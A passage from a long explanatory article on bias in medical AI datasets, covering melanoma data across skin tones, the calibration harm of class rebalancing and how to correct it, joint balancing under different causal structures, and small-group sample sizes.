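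When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test sets to correct for differences in age and disease rates, part of the racial disparity in the models' errors disappeared, which suggests that the mix of patients accounts for some of it. But resampling relies on the labels being correct. If the hospitals that supplied the training data tend to miss disease in Black patients, the labels in a test set drawn from the same hospitals would have the same errors.

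Jones and Glocker deliberately created an error of this kind. They relabelled a random 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, trained models on the altered labels, and tested them on the original ones. Accuracy for the mislabelled group fell further when a model could easily recognise the group from the image. Groups were easiest to recognise in chest X-rays, from which a model can detect a patient's age, sex and race. Where the groups were hard to tell apart, the models lost no significant accuracy, apparently because what they learned from the correctly labelled group carried over. Jones and Glocker could measure the loss of accuracy only because they had kept the original labels, and a developer whose patients really were underdiagnosed has no such labels to test against.

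### Asking whether a difference would persist

Jones and colleagues suggest deciding which differences a model should learn by imagining an unbiased setting in which people will use it and asking whether each difference would still exist there. They call this simplistic, but it handles the clearest cases well. For example, age would still raise the risk of Alzheimer's disease, whereas a labelling program's trouble with Spanish has nothing to do with the patients.

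The skin clinic is a harder case because the right rate depends on how the model is used. Suppose a hospital uses the model on the same kind of patients who supplied the training data. Access is still unequal, so 25% of group B's patients at that clinic still have the disease, and a model that assumes 10% will underestimate their risk. The "unbiased" rate is the one the clinic would see if everyone could reach it, but its actual patients are only those who can. A doctor assessing someone who has already arrived needs the clinic's rate, while a screening programme for people who never came needs the rate in the whole group.

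A legitimate difference in the training data can also fail to hold elsewhere. Jones and colleagues warn that a hospital may use different criteria to diagnose osteoporosis than the hospitals that supplied the training data, even if they all use age sensibly.

They also acknowledged that a dataset may contain both legitimate and illegitimate differences, and they knew of no image-analysis method that could handle both. Resampling, for example, may help with a prevalence disparity caused by unequal access but not with careless labels. Melanoma, which causes most skin cancer deaths, involves both legitimate and illegitimate differences.

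### Melanoma as a mixed case

According to the American Cancer Society's *Key Statistics for Melanoma Skin Cancer*, about 3% of White Americans get melanoma in their lifetime, compared with 0.5% of Hispanic Americans and 0.1% of Black Americans. Lighter skin is a major risk factor, so some skew is certainly natural. With roughly five White Americans for every Black American, a 30-fold difference in risk implies about 150 White patients for every Black patient. A representative set of 10,000 melanomas from these two groups would include only about 66 Black patients.

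Some of the 30-fold difference may reflect how closely doctors look for melanoma, since looking closely can lead to overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused harm. Dermatology Times' *Melanoma overdiagnosis rising among white patients* reports estimates that overdiagnosis accounted for 49.7% of melanomas diagnosed in White men in 2018 and 64.6% in White women. But discounting 60% of White cases and no Black cases would still leave a 12-fold difference.

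There is also evidence of a gap. *MST-AI* (Khalkhali, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that melanoma had already spread beyond its original site in 12.6% of non-Hispanic White patients and 34.1% of non-Hispanic Black patients at diagnosis. Patients diagnosed late are missing from a dataset of early melanomas, though they still appear in a dataset of all melanomas. On these figures, Black patients would make up about 0.5% of early melanomas, compared with 0.66% of all melanomas. For a developer who wants to detect melanoma early, an already tiny share would therefore be about a quarter smaller.

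Poor access to care may not explain all of the delay in diagnosis. Khalkhali and colleagues note that people with darker skin are prone to melanoma on the palms and soles and under the nails, where it may be easier to overlook. This difference in presentation has a biological origin and could delay diagnosis even in a fair health system.

The image collections are harder to assess because most don't record skin colour. In *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets*, Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2024) found skin type recorded in only three of 54 public datasets. These use the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I (skin that always burns in the sun) to type VI (skin that rarely burns). One has a single type VI image out of 1,494, and another has 635 out of 16,012, or 4%. Alipour and colleagues list low rates of skin cancer, unequal access to healthcare and poor image quality among the possible reasons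 for such shortages, and the counts are compatible with any of these. The archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration has more than 80,000 images but no skin-colour labels, so even the observed share in the formula is unknown.

The clinical study PROVE-AI tested a melanoma algorithm on 435 participants, 96% of whom were White, as Pham, Chan and colleagues (2026) report in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*. That is roughly the share we would expect among melanoma patients, given the incidence figures. But doctors would use the algorithm on anyone with a suspicious mole, and most of those people don't have melanoma. White people may be a smaller share of that population. Pham and colleagues also warn against using race as a substitute for pigmentation, so it is hard to compare incidence figures by race with image labels by skin type.

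### A melanoma detector and a general skin tool

In a melanoma detector's training data, the small number of melanomas in dark skin is mostly natural. Balancing the data until melanoma was equally common in every skin tone would teach the model a false risk. Late diagnoses still justify a search for early melanomas in dark skin, including on palms and soles. *New Primary and Secondary Prevention Measures for Cutaneous Melanoma* goes further and calls for correcting the under-representation of darker skin before clinical use, while acknowledging that melanoma is rarer there. A developer can correct the under-representation without distorting the risk by adding real images and keeping the predicted risks at their true level.

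The rarity of melanoma explains very little of the skew in a dataset for a tool that recognises skin conditions in general. Eczema and fungal infections occur in every skin tone, so the dataset should roughly match the patients who will use the tool. The model that Rikhye and colleagues tested chooses among 419 conditions. Of the 1,480 test cases with a known skin type, 63 (about 4%) were type V or VI. That share may be about right for the San Francisco area, since the ethnic mix of the cases matched the local census, but it would be a serious gap in a dataset for clinics in Uganda.

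Studies of dermatology AI have measured accuracy by skin tone, with mixed results. In *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, Dowie (2025) reviewed eight studies, most of which found lower accuracy on darker skin. One of them tested ChatGPT-4o on melanoma. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* describes a test of four consumer applications on 34 images per skin group. In *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026) tested OpenAI's December 2025 model on 92 magnified images from each of five skin-tone classes.

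| Test | Lightest group | Middle group | Darkest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o: melanomas recognised | 100% | 29% | 43% |
| Four applications: correct diagnoses | 25.0% | 22.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.2: malignant lesions flagged | 48% | 40% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2: harmless lesions cleared | 64% | 68% | 52% |

The ChatGPT-4o figures come from very few melanomas. The 95% interval is 57–100% for the lightest group and 16–75% for the darkest, so the true rates could be much closer together than the measured ones. The four applications gave nine more correct answers for the lightest group than for the darkest, out of 136 for each group, and that difference could easily be chance.

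Frederickson and colleagues found no systematic decline in GPT-5.2's overall performance on darker skin, but the kinds of errors it made differed. It caught more cancers and raised more false alarms in the darkest group, and it missed about half of the cancers in the lightest. Only 111 of the 5,240 lesions in the dataset they used were in the two darkest classes, which they had to merge.

*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the effect of skin tone from that of the mix of diseases, but its tests do not show whether low accuracy on dark skin comes from a shortage of dark skin in the training data. The paper took a model trained on skin-cancer images, mostly of light skin, and refitted only its last step for each new test. The model's average accuracy across diagnostic categories was 0.62 on familiar kinds of image and 0.21 on a collection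 of mainly non-cancerous conditions, where guessing would score 0.14. On another collection, with similar diagnoses in each skin-tone group, four models had gaps of 0.10 to 0.18 between their best and worst groups. The cancer model did worst on the lightest skin, while another model did worst on the darkest.

The comparison is rough because the tests had different numbers of possible answers and each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images. Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. Rikhye and colleagues found that their model's errors were associated with certain categories of disease and not with demographic factors, although 63 patients with the darkest skin types would be too few to reveal a modest difference. A Ugandan study in Dowie's review tested an application only on type VI skin. The application was right 80% of the time for dermatitis and never for fungal infections,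 a difference that skin tone alone can't explain.

*Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) found that skin tone explained little of the variation in how accurately models outlined lesions, while the lesion's own colour and its contrast with the surrounding skin mattered more. A developer who sees poor results in dark-skinned patients and adds only more images of skin cancer in dark skin may therefore be adding the wrong images, because the missing records may be of eczema and fungal infections.

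### Evidence from outside the dataset

To choose between a natural skew and a gap, a developer needs outside information about a group's true share, its inclusion rate, or both.

Disease registries, which collect diagnosed cases from a whole region, give the most direct estimate of the true share, but they can mislead because they count diagnoses, not disease. *Trends in histological subtypes of cutaneous melanoma in the Netherlands* cites a review of 28 studies whose estimates of melanoma overdiagnosis ranged from 29% to 60%, partly because it is hard to find an unscreened population for comparison. A 2022 estimate used Black Americans as the comparison group, and its author, Adamson, told Dermatology Times that the assumptions behind this choice were a limitation. If doctors miss melanomas in Black patients, the baseline is too low. Registry trends are also ambiguous. *Incidence of melanoma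 in situ among racial and ethnic minorities* suggests that increased surveillance may account for part of the recent rise in very early melanomas among non-White Americans.

Researchers can avoid relying on existing diagnoses by examining everyone in a random sample of the public, but this works poorly for rare diseases. At a lifetime risk of 0.1%, about ten of 10,000 Black Americans would develop melanoma, and a single round of examinations would find fewer. People can also refuse to take part, and those who distrust doctors may be missing from both the survey and the clinic.

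Recruitment and referral logs provide evidence about inclusion rates. Rikhye and colleagues published a log of the cases they dropped and why. They excluded 19 patients with several conditions, who may have been harder to diagnose, and a few whose pictures came from video visits, which they thought might be related to access to healthcare or skill with technology. They expected little effect because most of these exclusions were small. The larger weakness of any log is that it starts when a patient makes contact. A clinic can admit everyone referred to it and still see few patients from one group because family doctors rarely refer them.

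Biology can show that a natural difference is plausible. Pigmentation is a good reason to expect less melanoma in dark skin, but it doesn't establish whether the true difference is 12-fold or 30-fold, so missing data could still account for part of the difference in a dataset. People can also propose a biological reason for almost any difference they observe. In the 1880s, for example, some life insurers argued that Black customers would always die younger, treating the effects of slavery and poverty as permanent facts about a group.

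Following up the people who were left out often gives the most informative evidence, because they are the people the dataset lacks. Researchers can contact a sample of those who declined or didn't qualify, or check later whether they developed the disease. However, the people they can trace probably have more stable addresses and better access to care than those they can't. Follow-up also matters for labels. Dowie notes that dermatologists often label images as malignant or harmless without a later biopsy, so their mistakes remain in the data. Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, point out that skin tone can change how a condition looks and whether a doctor recognises it, so those mistakes may be more common in some groups.

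Developers will often ask a specialist instead of collecting any of this evidence. A specialist's judgement is valuable, but the same records may have shaped it. For example, doctors long thought of autism as mainly a condition of boys, but studies that screen whole populations find relatively more girls than clinic records do. Boys seem to be diagnosed more often partly for natural reasons, but the doctors' belief made the natural difference look larger than it was.

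Such a belief can confirm itself. Suppose a disease is equally common in two groups, but doctors expect it in only one and test 50% of that group's patients and 10% of the other's. The records will show five times as many cases in the group they expected, and new doctors will learn that ratio as fact. The stage of disease at diagnosis offers a partial check. If doctors overlook a group, its members will tend to have more advanced disease when they are diagnosed, as Black melanoma patients do. Faster-growing disease would have the same effect, so this check also needs other evidence to support it.

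Developers can use the formula to check the true share against the inclusion rates if they estimate the two from separate sources. If a group makes up 10% of the records but 25% of the population according to a registry, its members should have been about a third as likely as everyone else to be included. Referral logs that show a ratio near one third would support the registry figure. If the logs show equal inclusion, either the registry covers the wrong population or people in the group are dropping out before the logs begin, and the developer should find out which before changing the dataset.

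## What rebalancing does to a model's predictions

Even a developer who knows why a group or an outcome is rare can choose the wrong correction, partly because "balancing" a dataset can mean three things. Balancing groups gives every group the same share of the records. Balancing outcomes gives the dataset equal numbers of people with and without the outcome. Joint balancing makes the outcome equally common in every group.

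Suppose a dataset has 1,000 people from group A, 100 of whom have a disease, and 1,000 from group B, 10 of whom have it.

| Operation | Group A's share of the data | Disease in A | Disease in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Balancing groups | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Balancing outcomes | 69% | 66% | 15% |
| Joint balancing | 50% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Making all four combinations equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |

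Balancing groups changes nothing here because the groups are already the same size. If B had only 200 people, two of them sick, the developer would count each person in B five times, and the disease would still affect 10% of A and 1% of B. A model that can tell the groups apart can keep the right risk for each, but one that can't would be affected by the fall in the data's overall disease rate from 8.5% to 5.5%.

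Balancing outcomes has a larger effect. There are 1,890 healthy people and 110 sick ones, so each sick person has to count about 17 times as much as each healthy one. Most of the sick people are in A, which is why A's share of the data rises to 69%. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, work out the general rule for two groups and two outcomes:

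change in A's share = (½ − overall prevalence) × (A's share of the sick − A's share of the healthy).

Here that is 0.445 × 0.433, or about 0.19. A developer who balances only the outcomes can therefore create an imbalance between groups that were equal at the start.

### Correcting for a changed prevalence

Balancing outcomes distorts predicted probabilities in a way that a developer can calculate. A patient's odds of disease, given some test results, are the product of two numbers:

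odds given the results = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds of disease before anyone looks at the results, so they depend only on prevalence. The likelihood ratio is how much more common those results are in sick people than in healthy people. If a developer drops half of the healthy people at random, the prior odds double, but the remaining healthy people have the same mix of results as before. The likelihood ratio therefore stays the same, and

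true odds = model's odds × (true prior odds ÷ training prior odds).

For example, a developer might train a model on equal numbers of sick and healthy people when the disease affects 10% of patients. The true prior odds of disease are 1 to 9, but the training prior odds are 1 to 1. If the model predicts an 80% risk for a patient, the predicted odds are 4 to 1. Multiplying 4 by 1/9, the ratio of the true prior odds to the training prior odds, gives corrected odds of 0.44, or a probability of about 31%. A predicted risk of 50% becomes 10% after the same correction.

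The problem also arises without rebalancing. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) gives the example of case-control studies, in which researchers choose how many sick and healthy people to recruit. A model trained on data from such a study learns the ratio the researchers chose instead of the disease's prevalence in the population.

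The formula assumes that only the prevalence differs between the training data and the place where people use the model. Sick patients there have to resemble the sick patients in the training data, and healthy patients the healthy ones. Randomly dropping or repeating records satisfies this assumption, but moving a model to a new clinic may not. If the training data came from a hospital that treats advanced disease and the new clinic sees milder cases, the likelihood ratio will also be wrong, and updating the prevalence won't fix it. Synthetic records can also break the assumption, because some of them may describe patients unlike any real ones.

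When the assumption holds, one correction works for every group. In the example with groups A and B, balancing outcomes multiplies the odds in both groups by about 17, so dividing all the odds by 17 brings the risks back to 10% and 1%. The correction doesn't change how patients rank by risk, so a developer who checks only how well the model ranks patients won't notice that the uncorrected probabilities are wrong.

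### Ovarian tumours and other clinical tests

Doctors who act on a predicted risk need calibration, which means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the people given a 10% risk, about 10% should have the outcome. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested how balancing outcomes affects calibration, using records of 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour in or near an ovary. The tumour was malignant in 20% of them.

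They predicted malignancy from the woman's age, the tumour's largest diameter and the number of small growths inside it. They used two versions of logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up the evidence from each feature. They trained the models on 2,695 women, once without correction and once after each of three ways of balancing the outcomes. The three methods were randomly dropping patients, randomly repeating patients, and SMOTE, which creates an artificial patient at a point between a real case and one of its nearest neighbours.

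All the models ranked the tumours of the other 674 women about equally well, with a 0.79 to 0.80 chance that a malignant tumour scored higher than a benign one. But balancing made the predicted probabilities much too high. The calibration intercept, the usual measure of whether predictions are too high overall, should be 0. It was close to 0 without a correction and between −1.32 and −1.50 after balancing, which means that the predicted odds were about 3.7 to 4.5 times too high. This is close to the result of the formula above, by which balancing should make the odds 4.2 times too high, because 518 women in the training data had malignant tumours and 2,177 did not.

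If doctors treated every prediction above 50% as malignant, the uncorrected models caught only about 30% of the cancers, while the balanced models caught 69–75%. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues got similar results without balancing by lowering the cut-off from 50% to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data. Balancing and lowering the cut-off both produced more false alarms.

A low cut-off often makes medical sense. A doctor who refers patients once their risk reaches 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary referrals for each necessary one. To test whether the models would lead to good decisions, van den Goorbergh and colleagues counted correct referrals and subtracted a penalty for unnecessary ones, which was larger at higher cut-offs. At cut-offs of 30% and above, the balanced models did worse than referring nobody.

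The researchers then simulated 24 kinds of dataset 2,000 times each, varying the size, the number of features and how common the outcome was. Balancing did not improve the model's ranking of people in the typical run for any kind of dataset. When only 1% of people had the outcome, balancing made the predicted odds at least 90 times too high in the typical run. The formula gives a factor of 99 for this case.

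This study covered only logistic regression. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) extended the simulations to more flexible methods, comparing 30 combinations of training method and correction in 18 scenarios. When outcomes were unbalanced, the corrected models generally overestimated risk. The main exception was the random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on repeated records, which often stayed well calibrated in the simulations. But the same combination overestimated the risk of death on real data from 34,098 intensive care patients.

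*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) moved from simulations to ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients in total. Some of the researchers who had developed earlier models retrained them, changing only the mix of outcomes in the training data. The ranking score fell by a median of 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the correction. The predicted probabilities usually became less accurate. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), rose by a median of 0.029 to 0.080.

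One of the ten tasks was to find undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of people in the dataset had. Andersen and colleagues' model scored 0.027 with the original data and 0.184 after balancing the data by dropping records of people without diabetes (lower is better). Giving everyone a 4% risk would score about 0.038, so the balanced model's probabilities were much worse than using no model, even though it ranked people just as well as the original. In a sepsis dataset, the models predicted survival, which was the common outcome, and balancing made them underestimate the chance of it.

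Researchers still publish models with this problem. The review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025) lists correction for class imbalance among the methodological flaws it found. In one of the models it covers, a person who died by suicide counted 124 times as much in training as a person who did not. Unless researchers later correct the predictions, weights like these can turn a true risk of 1 in 125 into a prediction of about 50%.

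None of these studies balanced demographic groups, so they don't show that doing so damages calibration in the same way. Calibration should usually be unharmed if the model can recognise the groups, because balancing them doesn't change the prevalence within each group. The studies are still relevant to dataset bias because methods that balance groups often balance outcomes too, as fully balancing the breast tumour images would.

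### Reasons to rebalance anyway

Some training methods rank patients better after rebalancing. In Carriero and colleagues' simulations where 2% of patients had the outcome, dropping records raised the ranking score from 0.71 to 0.84 for support vector machines and from 0.78 to 0.82 for random forests. But ordinary logistic regression also scored 0.84 on the uncorrected data, so a developer could have done at least as well by choosing that simpler method.

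Andersen and colleagues found one clear improvement in ranking among their ten datasets. For a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care, dropping records raised the ranking score from 0.88 to 0.91, but the Brier score got much worse, rising from 0.016 to 0.118. Dropping records did improve one aspect of the model's calibration, because its original predictions were far too extreme. The dataset also had more than 3.6 million blood-sugar records, so enough remained after most were discarded.

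Pozzolo's *When Is Undersampling Effective in Unbalanced Classification Tasks?* offers a theoretical reason for such mixed results, showing that dropping records distorts the probabilities and makes the trained model depend more on which records remain. Whether undersampling is still worthwhile is hard to predict because it depends on the size of the dataset, the training method, the degree of imbalance and other factors.

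Rebalancing can also help with training. Large models usually learn from small batches of records, and a batch may contain no examples of a rare outcome. Google's *Datasets*, part of its machine-learning teaching material, gives the example of a collection with 200 sunflowers and two roses, where most batches of 20 would contain no roses. Google suggests keeping only one in 25 sunflowers, which leaves eight, and counting each error on those eight 25 times. The batches then contain more roses, but because of the weighting, the model still learns that there are 100 sunflowers for every rose.

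This method separates learning what a rose looks like from learning how common roses are. It takes less work than correcting the probabilities afterwards, but eight sunflowers may be a poor sample of the original 200. Giving the rare class extra weight on the full dataset, by contrast, changes the prior odds. Miguel-Medina, Góngora Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, chose such weights over synthetic patients for a model of deaths after heart surgery, to avoid distorting the data. The weights left the records unchanged but made each death count about 11.5 times as much as each survival, which can inflate predicted risk just as repeating the records of patients who died would.

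Developers can also correct the predicted probabilities after training. In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues derived a correction for models trained on artificially balanced data and tested it in simulations and on data from a large stroke trial. The correction generally improved calibration and left the ranking unchanged. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues removed nearly all of the overestimation in their simulations by refitting a single number, the intercept, on the original data.

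For more flexible methods, refitting the intercept may not be enough. A second measure, the calibration slope, should be 1 and is lower when predictions are too extreme. In Carriero and colleagues' simulations with a 2% outcome, repeating records lowered the slope from 0.84 to 0.25 for XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another. Their recalibration corrected the average predicted risk but did not change the slopes. Refitting the slope as well could correct more of the miscalibration.

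*External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay* used logistic regression to predict which stroke patients would reach hospital late. The Brier score was 0.122 without SMOTE and 0.180 with it. Recalibrating the SMOTE model lowered the score to 0.123, removing almost all the error that SMOTE had added. The researchers recalibrated the model using outcomes from the second hospital, where they were testing it, so they said the recalibration needed confirmation at a third.

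Recalibration therefore removes the strongest objection to balancing outcomes, but the extra work is justified only if the developer also expects balancing to improve ranking or training. The evidence on when it does is still incomplete. Abdelhay, Shatnawi and colleagues (2025), in *Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models*, describe it as scattered across diseases and methods, and have published a plan for reviewing 15 years of research.

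### Joint balancing of groups and outcomes

Joint balancing removes the statistical link between group and outcome. In Schrouff and colleagues' definition, each record gets the weight

P(Y) P(Z) / P(Y, Z),

where Y is the outcome and Z is the group. The top of the fraction is the share of the data that a combination of group and outcome would have if the two were unrelated. The bottom is the share it actually has.

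In the example with groups A and B, half of all the people are in A, and 5.5% of all the people are sick. If disease and group were unrelated, sick people in A would be 2.75% of the data. They are actually 5%, so each gets a weight of 2.75 ÷ 5, or 0.55. Sick people in B are 0.5% of the data, so each gets a weight of 2.75 ÷ 0.5, or 5.5.

| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, sick | 100 | 0.55 | 55 |
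| A, healthy | 900 | 1.05 | 945 |
| B, sick | 10 | 5.5 | 55 |
| B, healthy | 990 | 0.95 | 945 |

Both groups now have a prevalence of 5.5%. The overall prevalence is still 5.5%, so a check of the model's average prediction would find nothing wrong.

If the disease really is ten times as common in A, the model will understate the risk in A and overstate it in B. Suppose it gives one person from each group a 20% risk. Restoring each group's true prior odds gives 32% for the person in A and 4% for the person in B. A doctor who treats patients with a risk of 10% or more would treat both, although the second person's true risk is less than half that threshold. A single correction would work for both groups after balancing outcomes, but not here. The developer would have to multiply the odds by about 1.9 in A and 0.17 in B, which amounts to undoing the balancing.

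But the same records could also come from selection, such as the unequal access to clinics that Jones and colleagues describe. If 5.5% of people in both groups have the disease, and the hospital saw too many of A's cases and too few of B's, joint balancing gives the right answer, provided the sick and healthy patients it saw are typical of the sick and healthy people in each group.

Even if both groups have the same risk, it may not be 5.5%. Suppose the disease affects 10% of each group, but the hospital missed most of B's cases. Joint balancing would then remove the false difference between the groups, but the model would predict only about half the true risk for both. With a reliable outside estimate of the prevalence, the developer could apply the prior-odds correction to everyone. But if B's missed cases were recorded as healthy people, no weighting will correct their labels.

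A large weight also adds no information about B, which still has only ten cases. Even so, developers have used reweighting outside medicine, for example in Amsterdam's model for detecting welfare fraud.

### Why joint balancing works in some causal structures

Joint balancing may fail to make the model ignore the group, even if a developer is right to remove the link between group and outcome. Schrouff and colleagues explain this with causal diagrams. In each diagram, an unobserved common cause links the outcome to another factor, such as a demographic group or the background of a photograph, and the developer doesn't want the model to use that link.

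They divided the input into parts. In a photograph of a bear, the animal's shape depends on the species, the snow depends on the place, and the colour of the fur may depend on both. A good model would use only the shape. They tested four structures by adding artificial links to existing datasets, balancing the data jointly, and measuring accuracy on data without the links.

| Structure | Accuracy on the balanced data | Accuracy without the unwanted links | Accuracy in the worst group |
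|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome and factor leave separate traces | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Input causes the outcome | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| A second factor also has an unwanted link | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| One trace depends on both outcome and factor | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Three of the tests used images of handwritten digits, and the model had to decide whether each digit was below 5. In the first, the researchers covered the top of each image with coloured noise, which was red in 95% of the images with low digits and 10% of those with high ones. Without balancing, the model was 93.7% accurate when colour was linked to the digit and 71.7% accurate when it wasn't. It was 38% accurate on its worst group. Joint balancing raised accuracy without the link to 88.0% and accuracy on the worst group to 83.6%.

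Balancing worked because the digit affects only the shape and the factor affects only the colour. Once colour and digit are unrelated in the training data, colour can't help the model predict the digit, and each class of digit has the same shapes whatever its colour. The medical equivalent is a disease that looks the same in both groups, while group membership affects the image separately. In the test, however, the original model was more accurate as long as colour still predicted the digit, so removing the link helps only if the link is likely to change or if there is another reason not to use it.

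In the second structure, the input influences the outcome instead of the other way round. Schrouff and colleagues used Amazon reviews, where the text affects whether readers vote a review helpful. They added one of two meaningless endings to common words, and a hidden factor linked the endings to the votes. Balancing made the model rely less on the endings, and its performance was about the same with and without the link. But its accuracy was only about 58%, and theory shows that balancing can discard useful information in this structure.

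Suppose there are 1,000 reviews with each ending, and half of each set is well written. Readers of the first set vote for 90% of the well-written reviews and 50% of the others, or 70% overall. Readers of the second set vote for 50% and 10%, or 30% overall. Joint balancing brings each set to a 50% rate by giving its common votes less weight and its rare votes more. In the first set, this gives more weight to unhelpful reviews, which are mostly badly written, so well-written reviews make up only 40% of the total weight. In the second set, they make up 60%. Balancing has created a link between quality and ending, which were unrelated before.

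In many health predictions, the inputs probably help to cause the outcome. Smoking and high blood pressure, for example, help to cause a future heart attack, whereas a tumour affects how a scan looks. Jointly balancing heart-attack data by group could therefore change how smoking relates to group, even if the developer wanted to change only the prevalence.

For the third test, the researchers returned to the digits and added a green cross, whose left or right position was also linked to the digit. They balanced the data for colour but not for the cross's position, and the model used that position in its predictions. Accuracy fell from 76.9% to 64.7% when the position was no longer linked to the digit. Similarly, if a developer balances medical images only by sex, the model could still rely on the type of scanner or the hospital.

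In the fourth test, the colour depended on the digit and the factor together. Balancing fails in this case. For example, suppose a warning light comes on if a patient is sick, belongs to group A, or both. Groups A and B are the same size and half of each is sick, so group and disease are unrelated and the data are already balanced. The light is on for everyone in A and for the sick half of B. Two-thirds of these patients are sick, so a model given only the light predicts a 67% risk for them and 0% for everyone else. Its average prediction is 67% in A and 33% in B, but the true rate in both is 50%.

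Schrouff and colleagues also tried adding a training penalty on predictions that vary with the unwanted factor. This substantially improved the worst group's accuracy in the fourth structure but made results worse in the third, apparently because the model relied on the green cross alone. For the Amazon reviews, the penalty worked better on the original data than on the balanced data, because balancing had already linked the text's useful content to the endings. Combining two corrections can therefore produce a worse model than either correction alone.

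Developers seldom know the true diagram, so Schrouff and colleagues also looked for clues to it in a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to detect blond hair. About half of the women have blond hair, compared with 7% of the men. Joint balancing raised accuracy on balanced test images from 79.1% to 83.9%, and from 31.4% to 67.4% in the worst group, which still left a large gap. Starting from a model already trained on other images raised accuracy further but did not clearly reduce the difference in errors between men and women. Adding the penalty when training on the original data lowered the worst group's accuracy to 14.6%, as expected if the photographs had a second unwanted factor. In such cases, they suggest controlling for all the recorded factors at once, but this leaves out any unrecorded factors.

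## When a group's share is right but its numbers are too small

In the faithful set of 10,000 breast cancers, men's share is correct, so there is no data gap to close. But 89 men may be too few to show how the disease looks in men, so a model trained on the set could still predict badly for them, which would harm them even though the shortage is natural. The set would then lack coverage, which means having enough examples of each group to learn from, whatever the group's share.

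### What a group's error depends on

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, approximate the error within a group by a formula with three parts:

error on group g ≈ a_g / n_g^p + b_g / n^q + c_g

Here n_g is the number of records from the group and n is the total number. The coefficient a_g reflects how much the error depends on having records from the group itself, b_g reflects how much it depends on having records from any group, and c_g is the error that remains however much data there is. The exponents p and q set how quickly more records reduce the error.

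Suppose tumour size affects an outcome equally in both sexes, but the outcome is always a little higher in men. Everyone's records help estimate the effect of size, but only men's records show how much higher the men's outcome is. With 89 men, that second estimate stays rough no matter how many women the dataset contains.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets. In a collection of skin-lesion images, p was about 0.2 for patients aged 55 or over, and images of younger patients did almost nothing to improve results for older ones. Doubling the number of older patients would therefore cut their error by only about 13%. Results for younger patients did improve with the total number of images, so images of older patients helped them. These estimates are rough, since quite different values can fit the same results.

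The formula does not include a group's share of the data. That share still matters when a model is too simple to fit both groups, but it only partly explains a group's poor results.

### Weighting 89 men up to half the total

If a developer reweights the 10,000 records so that men make up half of the total, each man counts as 5,000 ÷ 89, or about 56 records, and each woman as about half a record. The usual way to measure the cost is the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted records that would give an equally precise average:

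effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

where w is each record's weight. For the reweighted set this is

10,000² / (89 × 56.18² + 9,911 × 0.5045²) ≈ 353.

An average over the reweighted set is therefore about as precise as one over 353 patients, assuming that men's and women's records vary equally. Adding more women would barely help, because the effective sample size could not exceed 356, four times the number of men, however many were added. Adding another 89 men would raise it to about 700.

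For men alone, the effective sample size is 89 both before and after weighting, because all the men have the same weight. The weights add no information about men. If several of the 89 happen to come from a laboratory with an unusually pale stain, each of those pale samples also counts 56 times.

The small number of men also makes test results less precise. If a model is 80% accurate on men, a test on all 89 would have a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the women. But most of the men are needed for training. A test set with 30% of the records would contain about 27 men, and the margin of error would rise to 15 points.

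### Experiments on the sex ratio

Several research groups have deliberately varied the sex ratio of a training set and measured the effect. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained models to recognise 14 conditions in chest X-rays. Women supplied 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images, and each condition was equally common in the images of women and men. The researchers repeated the comparison on 20 random splits of the data.

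Models trained on one sex did worse on the other. When a sex supplied only 25% of the images, its results, averaged over the conditions, were also significantly worse than with a balanced set. Raising its share from 50% to 100% brought no significant further gain. The pattern held for three network designs and in a second collection of X-rays. A quarter of such a collection is still thousands of images, so the poor results at 25% were not due to having only a handful of examples.

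In *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) had far fewer cases, with only 272 of the 220,838 people with fatty liver disease in their records developing liver cancer. In one version of the test, they hid the last two years of records before diagnosis so the model could not rely on signs of a cancer already present.

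Mendez, Jafarpisheh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of sex bias on AI models in musculoskeletal ultrasound*, trained models to detect swelling in 5,000 knee ultrasound images, half from each sex. The published rates imply that about four-fifths of the test images showed swelling, so a model can raise its accuracy by predicting swelling often. On men's images, the model trained only on women was more accurate than the one trained only on men (87.4% versus 84.5%), but it correctly identified fewer of the healthy knees (77% versus 86%). The table below therefore averages the share of swollen knees detected and the share of healthy knees correctly identified.

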